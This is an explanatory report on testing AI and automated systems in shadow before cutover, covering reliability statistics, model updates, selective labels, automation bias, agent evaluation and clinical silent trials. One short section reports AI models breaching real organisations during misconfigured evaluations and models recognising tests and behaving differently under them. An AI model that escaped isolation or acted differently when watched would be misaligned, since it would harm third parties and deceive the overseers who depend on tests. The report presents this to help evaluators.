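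Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the system meets its design target". The method then uses the least favourable of all the detailed sets of prior beliefs that fit the statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles without a death would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as American drivers, who had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013.

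| Belief before the road test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| None used (the rule of three) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | 69 million |
| 10% confident of the same | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length, while weak evidence makes it longer than the rule of three would. The argument therefore depends on whether an organisation can justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification might come partly from a simple safety mechanism, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify separately from the complex software. A payroll office might rely on a supplier's record with employers that have similar pay rules, but a sales presentation wouldn't be enough.

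The saving also depends on a test without failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may be even less confident after a successful test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to calculate a worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure, which is closer to what a manager wants to know.

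### Events that come once a year

A parallel run from March to May will not test Christmas overtime, however many payslips it compares. Payroll offices also handle annual bonuses, pay awards and tax returns, and hospitals deal with winter flu. A comparison that finds no discrepancies in one season is weak evidence about work that happens only in another. Zhao and colleagues treat using a summer road test to predict winter safety as a change of conditions, which may call for further testing.

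Even a full year provides only one example of each annual event. If year-ends are counted as cases, the original equation with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance of a failed year-end. Five clean year-ends lower that bound to 45 per cent. The four-quarter parallel run that some banks must complete also includes each annual event only once, although it covers every season.

An office with good records could test five year-ends in a week by replaying past years. The replay would use the tax rules and pay scales of those years, so it couldn't test changes made since. It would also miss the manual work around the calculation, as Gleason warned in 1968. An office that can't replay a year-end could keep the old process running until it has compared the two processes on a live one, even if it had enough ordinary cases months earlier.

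### Stopping when the results look good

A project team that checks the results every week, and stops as soon as they favour the new system, is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. If the two processes are equally accurate, a single test at the usual 5 per cent threshold will wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. If the team tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find a difference about 14 per cent of the time. With ten tests, the figure is 19 per cent. The team can avoid this by deciding in advance when to test and using a stricter threshold. For five tests, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent each time keeps the overall risk of a false finding at 5 per cent.

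Restarting the count after an error causes a similar problem. A system that makes serious errors in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. If the team dismisses each error as a one-off and starts again, the system has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Whoever approves the cutover therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

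Stopping early because the new system is doing badly is less risky. The old process still decides every case, so at worst the organisation delays or loses a system that would have turned out well.

### When the system changes

Correcting an error properly is better than dismissing it, but the corrected system is no longer quite the one the organisation tested. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad correction could make software less reliable by any amount, so engineers can't add the hours of operation before the correction to the hours after it. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to regain confidence was to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the change.

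Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the earlier evidence still counts after an update. In their example, a self-driving car has completed the necessary 69 million miles when its maker releases a new version. If assessors are certain that the new version is no less safe, they need no more miles. If they are 99 per cent confident, they need another 19 million. At 80 per cent, they need another 170 million, more than twice what they would need if they restarted the test with the original 90 per cent belief about the new version.

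Providers of AI models can make such changes without asking the organisations that use them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update models on their own servers while customers' software keeps using the same address. Providers usually publish release notes but rarely disclose which tasks the new version does worse.

A better model can still fail on cases that its predecessor handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, replacing Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the judgements that the older model had got right. An overall score would show the improvement but not these new errors. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8 per cent of the judgements that the newer model had got right, so an organisation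 that returns to an earlier model gives up whatever the update had improved.

Researchers disagree about how much testing to repeat after an update. Under the strictest proposal, *Recursive Governance* (2026), an organisation suspends its AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) when the provider releases a new version, discards the record of normal behaviour used to monitor it, and validates it again from the beginning. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, would re-examine only the evidence that the update affects. This saves work, but with a large language model it may be hard to know in advance which evidence an update will affect.

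*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) offers a practical compromise for industrial equipment. Operators fix the model version, record it with every decision and replay a stored set of faults whenever they update the model. They accept the update if a separate checking program approves the proposed actions, even if the wording of the model's answers changes.

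An office could do the same with cases from its parallel run. If it has correct answers for 10,000 old cases and the new model answers 400 of them differently from the old one, staff need to look at only those 400 and can use McNemar's test to compare the two versions. The office would still need some current cases, because the stored ones gradually stop resembling its work. It should also repeat the comparison after other material changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that organisations change the instructions they give a model and the documents it consults, and concludes that validation has to be continuous. It recommends starting with a shadow deployment for high-risk uses.

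An automated system's underlying model may be withdrawn before a long parallel period ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of models, and OpenAI's models page listed it for removal from ChatGPT that October. A year-long comparison using ChatGPT that began at the model's release would have continued for about six months after its removal. OpenAI did not plan to remove GPT-5.5 from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, so an organisation that built its system on the API had longer to run the comparison.

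At 10,000 cases a month, an organisation could collect 3,000 clean cases in nine days and still use the model for most of those six months. Collecting 30,000 would take three months, and 300,000 would take 30 months, five times as long as the model was available in ChatGPT. Reynolds accepts that rapid turnover can make some uses impractical. To support the strongest of these claims, an organisation would have to secure a fixed version for several years, or show that enough of the earlier evidence still applied after each update.

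## What cannot be learned while the new system has no effect

A longer parallel period gives a better estimate of how often the new system's answers are right, but no evidence about what would happen if those answers took effect, because during a shadow deployment they never do. This limitation hardly matters for payroll, since the correct wage is the same whichever process calculates it. It matters much more when a decision changes what happens next, as when a lender grants a loan or a judge releases a defendant.

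### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a loan officer refuses an application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "labels" are the known outcomes, and they are selective because the human decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the system when it rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, because the company knew whether those applicants repaid, but not when it approved applicants the officers had rejected, because they never received loans.

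Suppose a lender runs a new system in shadow on 1,000 applications:

| | System would approve | System would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 540 | 60, of whom 24 defaulted and 36 repaid |
| Officers refused | 100, outcome unknown | 300, outcome unknown |

Only the cases on which the officers and the system disagree affect the comparison. The officers approved 60 loans that the system would have refused. The officers were wrong on 24 of these and the system on 36, so the system made 12 more errors. In the other 100 disagreements, the officers refused applicants whom the system would have approved, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If all 100 would have repaid, the system makes 88 fewer errors than the officers overall. If all would have defaulted, it makes 112 more. The system makes fewer errors than the officers if fewer than 44 of the 100 would have defaulted,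 but the shadow run contains no evidence of how many would have.

D'Amour gives a general formula for the width of this range:

*width = (1 + c) × share of cases that the humans refused and the system would approve*

Here c is the harm of wrongly refusing someone relative to the harm of wrongly approving someone. With equal harms and a 10 per cent share, the width is 20 percentage points, which matches the example. The formula does not include the number of applications, so running the system on ten times as many would not narrow the range. Choosing c is also awkward, because defaults cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals mostly harm applicants and never appear in the accounts.

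In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that testing a credit model only on the loans a lender made overstates the model's performance, because the approved applicants are the ones the lender already considered least risky. They had an unusual sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, so they could test models on the full range of applicants. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants to train a better model brought only modest gains. Correcting the evaluation for the bias was more useful, and their results suggest that it could raise profit by about 8 per cent when a lender uses it to decide how many applicants to accept.

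Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. For example, a lender might assign applications to its officers at random, with the most lenient officer approving 70 per cent and a stricter one approving 50 per cent. From the lenient officer's loans, the lender removes those that the system rates as riskiest until the remainder equals 50 per cent of that officer's applications. It knows how every remaining loan turned out, so it can compare their default rate with the stricter officer's. The comparison is valid even if the officers relied on impressions that they never wrote down. The method can't show how the system would perform on applicants whom even the most lenient officer would refuse, and those may be the people the system is supposed to reach.

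### Estimating the missing outcomes from past choices

If chance played some part in the old process's decisions, its records contain more evidence. The usual way to extract it is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observed outcome more heavily the less likely the old process was to produce it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the estimate as:

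*V = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ*

For case i of n, xᵢ is the recorded information, aᵢ is the action the old process took and rᵢ is the result, such as the profit on a loan. The bottom of the fraction, π₀, is the probability that the old process takes that action in a case of that kind, and the top, π, is the probability that the new system would. V is the average result expected from the new system.

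Take a lender with 200 applicants. A repaid loan earns £100, a default costs £500 and a refusal earns nothing. The new system would approve everyone, so π is 1 for every approval and the weight is simply 1/π₀:

| Applicants | Chance of approval under the old process | Loans made | Profit on those loans | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 80% | 80 (4 defaults) | £5,600 | 1.25 | £7,000 |
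| 100 borderline | 20% | 20 (4 defaults) | −£400 | 5 | −£2,000 |

Each borderline loan represents itself and four similar applicants whom the lender refused. The weighted total profit is £5,000, or £25 per applicant, slightly less than the £26 that the old process earned. A manager who looked only at the 100 loans would see an average profit of £52 and might expect £10,400 from approving all 200 applicants, more than twice the weighted total.

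The estimate depends heavily on 20 loans, and one more default among them would cut it from £25 to £10 per applicant. If the old process approved only one borderline applicant in a hundred, each of those loans would carry a weight of 100.

The method fails when the old process never takes an action that the new system would take. Say the lender also has 100 applicants with court judgments for debt, whom its officers always refuse and the new system would approve. There are no such loans to weight, so these applicants add nothing to the total, and the estimate for all 300 applicants is a profit of £5,000, or about £17 per applicant. If these loans would have lost £100 each, the true result is a loss of about £17 per applicant. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the error equals the entire return on the untried actions, and more data from the same process does not reduce it. *Learning under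 selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is normal in such work, because people whom experts find easy to refuse never enter the data.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle actions the old process never tried: forbidding the new system to take them, predicting their results, and considering only systems that seldom choose them. They found the third particularly effective. All three make the estimate of the new system's performance safer, but none shows how refused applicants would have behaved if accepted.

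The weights can also be wrong if, within each group, the old process chose people for reasons that aren't in the records. If the officers met the borderline applicants and picked the 20 who seemed most reliable, those 20 would probably repay more often than the other 80, and multiplying their results by five would make the new system look too good. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when decision-makers have information that the algorithm lacks, the data may support only a range of possible results, and an exact answer requires further assumptions.

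An organisation can avoid guessing at the probabilities by setting them itself. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) studied how to do this for services that recommend music or films in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations concentrated on the promising recommendations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly. A lender could apply the same idea by approving a random share of the applicants whom its officers would refuse and the system would accept. It would lose money on some of them, and the system would no longer run purely in shadow, because its output would help determine who received a loan.

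### How staff respond to an output they can see

An organisation that hides the new system's output from its staff learns nothing about how they would use it. They may accept wrong answers (automation bias), ignore correct ones, or work around the system, for instance by re-entering a case until it gives the answer they want. Silent trials of clinical AI often neglect these human factors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate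 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning.

Physicians with unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases where they appeared, scores on those cases fell by roughly twice as much. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Few organisations would deploy a tool that was wrong half the time, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial shows that a tool's errors spread to trained physicians but not whether they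 would be better off without the tool.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how physicians performed without AI help. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They saw the answer and sources from an AI assistant called CORA after answering, and could then revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

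In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, two tools with the same error rate in a silent trial could do very different amounts of harm in use if one tool's mistakes were more convincing.

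The effect also varies between tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent on the same measure for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. They replaced a wrong judgement with a correct one only 29 times, so when the advice moved an estimate across the relevant threshold, it did harm more often than good. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

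A system's good record may make staff less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers rated only 45.5 per cent of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent when the suggestions were right. The figures for inexperienced readers were 19.8 and 79.7 per cent. Every group began with correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to trust. The results still suggest caution about telling staff that a system has just completed a silent trial without a mistake.

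Staff may also see good reason not to follow a tool. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history produced a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it. Hearings were randomly assigned to show the judge this recommendation or withhold it. In the 943 hearings where the judge did not see it, the decision differed from the recommendation 30 per cent of the time. A silent trial would have produced only this figure. In the 948 hearings where the judge did see it, the figure was 25 per cent. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the judges' error rate did not improve. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the judges to decide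 alone, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

The trial's design also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Hearings were assigned at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of defendants who would behave well if released without bail. Suppose there are 600 in each group. If judges release 500 of them without bail in one group and 520 in the other, they have wrongly required bail from 100 defendants in the first group and 80 in the second. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if each group contained 700 such defendants, so the researchers could measure the improvement without knowing how many mistakes the judges made in total. An organisation can use this design while people still make every decision, but the staff have to see the system's output.

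### People who adapt to the new system

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that a defendant's behaviour depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. That is plausible if the defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw a score, but less so once an organisation announces that a machine decides.

A prediction is called performative when it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model rates as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the model estimates a 10 per cent risk of default for each of 100 borrowers. During a shadow deployment they pay the ordinary rate, 10 of them default, and the model looks accurate. After cutover the lender charges them more because of the same estimate, and 15 default.

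If the lender retrains the model on the new results, it will predict 15 per cent and look accurate again, even though the higher interest caused five of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that predictions of this kind can always be made accurately and efficiently, however they influence events, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after cutover is therefore weak evidence that a system is doing good.

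Applicants may also change what they submit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes borrowers who alter their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse studied the same kind of response in recruitment and admissions in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*. An employer could end up choosing the applicants who were best at guessing what the AI would score highly.

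In a shadow deployment, applicants write for a human reader, so the employer tests its system on applications unlike those it will receive later. Organisations cannot always keep the change quiet, since new laws require them to disclose that they use AI for assessment. Staff adapt as well. A benefits officer who learns that a certain phrase sends a claim to the front of the queue may start using it for every claimant who seems desperate. Even a pilot may not reveal such adaptation if it is too small or too short for anyone to learn how the system behaves.

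### Cases that unfold over several steps

The comparisons so far involve one decision per case. An AI agent may take dozens of actions on a case, and each action can change the situation the agent faces when it chooses the next one.

Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number. A clerk emails the supplier, receives the number the next day and pays. An agent running in shadow on the same invoice would have rejected it. The supplier might then have sent a corrected invoice, telephoned to complain or stopped deliveries, but the record contains only its reply to the clerk's email, so the later events in the clerk's case are not evidence of how the case would have gone under the agent.

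If an agent independently chooses the same action as the clerk 95 per cent of the time at each step, only 36 per cent of 20-step cases will follow the recorded path to the end. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't solve this, because the weights multiply with each step. If the old process had an even chance of taking the agent's preferred action at each of ten steps, only about one recorded case in 1,024 would match the agent throughout, and it would have a weight of 1,024. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of weighting methods grows exponentially with sequence length. Like Douglas and colleagues, they confine their methods to single decisions.

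One answer is to replay the case step by step. The evaluators show the agent the situation the clerk faced, record the action it proposes, then move it to the clerk's next situation regardless of what it proposed. This is cheap and safe, and it gives a comparison at every step. But the agent always starts from the clerk's competent work, so the evaluators can't see whether it would notice its own mistakes or make them worse. Replay also counts a different but equally good route as a disagreement. For example, an agent would appear to have failed if it looked up the missing order number itself instead of asking the supplier.

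A simulated environment lets the agent continue along its own path. The organisation builds a copy of its accounts system, adds artificial suppliers that reply to messages, and judges each case by whether the right supplier receives the right amount. This can reveal mistakes that accumulate over many steps, and evaluators can repeat the same case as often as they like. The result depends on how realistic the suppliers are. If they always answer promptly and politely, evaluators will learn little about how the agent deals with an angry or dishonest supplier. Evaluators can partly check the simulation by running the clerk's recorded actions through it and seeing whether it reproduces what really happened, but this tests it only on the paths that clerks already take.

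In supervised live use, the agent works on real cases and a person approves each action before it takes effect. The suppliers and their replies are real, unlike in the other two methods. The earlier difficulties remain, because nobody learns what a blocked action would have led to, and a supervisor who has approved 200 sensible actions in a row may not look closely at the next one. Approved actions also have real consequences, so supervised use is part of a staged handover rather than shadow deployment.

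If an organisation can afford all three, it makes sense to start with replay, which is the cheapest, then use simulation, and finish with supervised use, which is the riskiest. Replay can eliminate agents that make poor choices even in familiar situations, and simulation can eliminate those that can't recover from an error. Supervised use can then focus on the remaining question of how real people and systems respond.

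### Isolation and behaviour under test

A shadow test of a capable AI system is valid only if the system can't act on the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to verify that the system is isolated before the test begins.

A shadow deployment is also a reliable test only if the system behaves during it as it would in use. Some models can recognise signs that they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in a shadow deployment is weaker evidence of how they will behave after cutover.

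## Silent trials of clinical AI

Hospitals usually run a silent trial after testing a tool on old records and before letting clinicians use it. Old records are tidier than live ones, because late test results have arrived and staff have corrected many mistakes. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted tool that predicted sepsis poorly when outside researchers tested it. A silent trial can expose such a weakness before the tool affects anyone's treatment.

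### How a hospital runs one

Technicians first give the tool read-only access to live records, so that it can't change anything clinicians rely on. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a program at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, that runs every morning on all the cardiology outpatients due that day. It estimates each patient's risk of death or an unplanned admission within two years and lists the five factors that most influenced the estimate. The results go into the electronic record, where researchers can open them but nobody uses them to guide treatment. A hospital that stores hidden results in the record should check who has access to them, especially if some researchers also treat the patients.

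The evaluators then wait for the reference standard, which some tools get quickly. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment in 2024 at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers could check each prediction as soon as the child went home. Cancer screening takes longer, because a tumour that everyone missed may not be found until the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next screen.

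*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Google's mammogram-reading AI. The first used old scans from 115,973 women, whose records covered the following 39 months. In the second, the researchers ran the AI silently at 12 sites in London and counted only the cancers found within about three months. The silent phase could therefore show whether the AI detected cancers that the human readers also found, but not whether it detected the ones they missed.

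Most such tools produce a score, and the hospital has to choose how high a score must be before it would act. Kelly and colleagues based their threshold on scans from 2016. About two weeks into the silent phase, they found that the AI would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. They raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

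The old threshold no longer suited scans from 2023, but the AI could still tell scans with cancer from healthy ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both phases. AUROC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers could spot this quickly because a recall rate doesn't need a reference standard. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using silent deployment to estimate how many alerts a tool will produce. It also recommends looking at subgroups separately and checking calibration, for example whether about 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the event.

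An overall figure can hide large differences between subgroups. On the old mammograms, Google's AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on an older model. But a silent trial may be too small to check for missed disease in each subgroup. The London phase covered 9,266 cases but only 73 cancers.

At the end of a silent trial, the hospital decides whether to use the tool, revise and retest it, or abandon it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends moving from a silent phase to a pilot and then to a study of patient outcomes with a comparison group. It also recommends that hospitals set limits in advance and suspend any tool that falls outside them. Some tools never get past the silent phase. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa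 McCradden, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, calls that hospital's silent trial the "algorithm graveyard".

### The SickKids kidney trial

Kwong and colleagues' own tool, also from SickKids, failed its first silent trial, but its performance later recovered. The tool was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys when urine doesn't drain properly. The condition often resolves by itself, but some children need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The team trained the model to predict from an ultrasound scan whether a kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They hoped to spare some children the invasive tests and to operate sooner on others.

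The original data consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it silently on 523 scans from 150 new patients. Doctors treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions, which a separate research team recorded. The researchers later checked which children had needed surgery, and the AUROC in this trial was 0.50. At the threshold the team had set to catch 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys, the model flagged every scan.

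The team suspected three causes. The children in the silent trial were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The new images were also PNGs, while the original ones were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space. Adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model made almost no difference, but converting the new images to JPEGs before the model read them solved most of the problem.

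| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, after also converting to JPEG | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

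The AUROC of 0.85 was not an independent result, because the team had used the same scans to find the fault. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. A version that did not use age and side did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.92, so the differences in age and side probably mattered little.

In the second silent trial, even the final model wrongly flagged about 290 scans, while correctly flagging about 73. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alert leads to another ultrasound, but not if it leads straight to an invasive test.

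The subgroup results also offer limited reassurance. The model caught at least 95 per cent of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, but the girls' scans included only six. A model that misses nearly 40 per cent of such cases could still catch all six by chance. The paper reports that the model correctly left more than 50 per cent of healthy kidneys unflagged in every group, but the figure in its own results is 48 per cent for children with swelling only on the left.

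Surgery was the reference standard, so a "correct" prediction partly meant one that agreed with what surgeons and families had chosen. Hiding the predictions at least prevented them from influencing those choices.

Doctors would probably have noticed within days if a live tool had flagged every child. They might have taken much longer to notice a format change that lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, so a silent trial is more valuable for catching faults of that size.

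### From silent results to live use

Few published studies follow a tool from a silent phase into use. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for research on clinical AI after the development stage and included 18 studies, only some of which covered live use.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both phases for an administrative tool, a model that predicts which patients will miss their MRI appointments. The model, trained on 38,141 appointments at University Hospital Zurich, had a modest AUROC of 0.65 on appointments held back from training. This fell to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on another 5,882 appointments.

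The hospital's work had changed in the meantime. The model relied heavily on whether the record included a reason for the appointment. About 13 to 15 per cent of records lacked one between 2015 and 2019, compared with 5 to 6 per cent by the live phase. Prostate scans grew from 2 or 3 per cent of appointments in the training data to 5 per cent during the silent test and nearly 10 per cent by the end of the live phase.

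For nine months in 2023, the hospital used the predictions to decide whom to remind. Twice a week, a scheduling coordinator phoned a random selection of the high-risk patients a few days before their appointments. Of the 274 patients in this group, 21.9 per cent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 per cent of the 460 high-risk patients in the control group. The results make a large benefit unlikely but are compatible with a reduction of up to about six percentage points. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4 against 26.7 per cent), but people who answer their phones may be more likely to keep appointments anyway.

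The silent test correctly showed that the model performed poorly and was getting worse. It could not show whether phone calls would help, because nobody phoned patients during the test. Of the patients called, 42 per cent didn't answer, which would have been a problem even with a perfect model.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system went through similar stages, though the last was an experiment and not live care. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses events or raises false alarms, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects in old notes. During three silent months in 2025, covering 884 notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The silent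 scores are not quite comparable with the earlier one, because they also covered whether the system had recorded the cause of the side effect and the doctor's certainty about it. The researchers still expected some decline, because doctors' notes and the mix of patients had changed.

Seventeen research staff then reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the staff were more likely to get every detail of a note right. They also agreed with one another far more often. However, their accuracy in grading the severity of side effects did not clearly improve, so some of the extra agreement may have come from accepting the same suggestions, a form of automation bias.

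The silent phase could not have predicted these gains, because nobody was using the output. In both Zurich and this study, the silent results corrected optimistic figures from old data. Poor silent results are a good reason to stop or revise a tool, but silent testing cannot show that using the tool will help.

### Tools that advise and tools that replace a reader

The SickKids and Zurich tools were meant to add to existing work. A kidney specialist would still examine the child, and would carry on much as before if the hospital withdrew the tool. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* distinguishes this kind of support from AI that replaces a human reader, which removes part of the human process.

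In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and further reviewers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. Kelly and colleagues want Google's AI to replace the second reader. When they simulated this on old scans, human readings before arbitration fell by 46 per cent, though arbitration readings rose by 60 per cent. One person and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two people had found, but found 231 that two people had missed.

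A silent trial can compare the AI directly with the second reader it would replace, but evaluators still have to guess how arbitrators will handle the new disagreements and how the first reader will behave without a second person checking. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, their study of a different AI in north-east Scotland. They simulated letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall a woman. In the simulation, this cut the workload by 37 per cent without missing any of the cancers that routine screening had found, but they assumed that people would read scans the same way under the new arrangement.

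Results from live use suggest that partial replacement can work. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, about 90 per cent of scans went to a single reader supported by AI. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The trial used a different AI product, so it can't confirm the British simulations.

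A service that replaced the second reader with AI would still need some human second readers. In the Scottish study, about one in ten mammograms fell outside the AI's intended use, so it could not read them. Keeping readers for these cases would make it easier to return to double reading, but the service would need far fewer of them than before and could lose much of their skill.

The National Health Service (NHS) would also have to change its rules, which require two human readers, and its screening software, which could not automatically accept an AI's results at the time of Kelly and colleagues' study. If the NHS later returned to double reading, it might have to reverse those changes too.

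### When the hidden output is right

During a silent trial, researchers may hold a correct warning that the patient's doctors never see. On the old mammograms, Google's AI flagged about a quarter of the cancers that readers had missed and that were found later. If the same proportion held in the London silent phase, the AI would have flagged roughly 20 women with a missed cancer. But it flagged more than 900 women, and nobody could have known at the time which 20 had a missed cancer. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS) Part C*, describes a design that explicitly avoided any chance of the AI's output influencing care.

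Silent trials hide a tool's output from doctors for good reasons. The tool is unproven, false alarms lead to needless tests and worry, and doctors who see the output no longer provide an independent comparison. These reasons are weaker when a warning is serious and easy to check, or when early results show that the tool is often right.

De Vries and colleagues found a way to act on the AI's warnings without affecting the comparison with human readers. Two readers, and arbitrators where necessary, decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the AI's output. The service released the output only when the AI recommended recalling a woman and the readers had not. Reviewers then re-examined 1,345 mammograms, most for under 30 seconds, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers.

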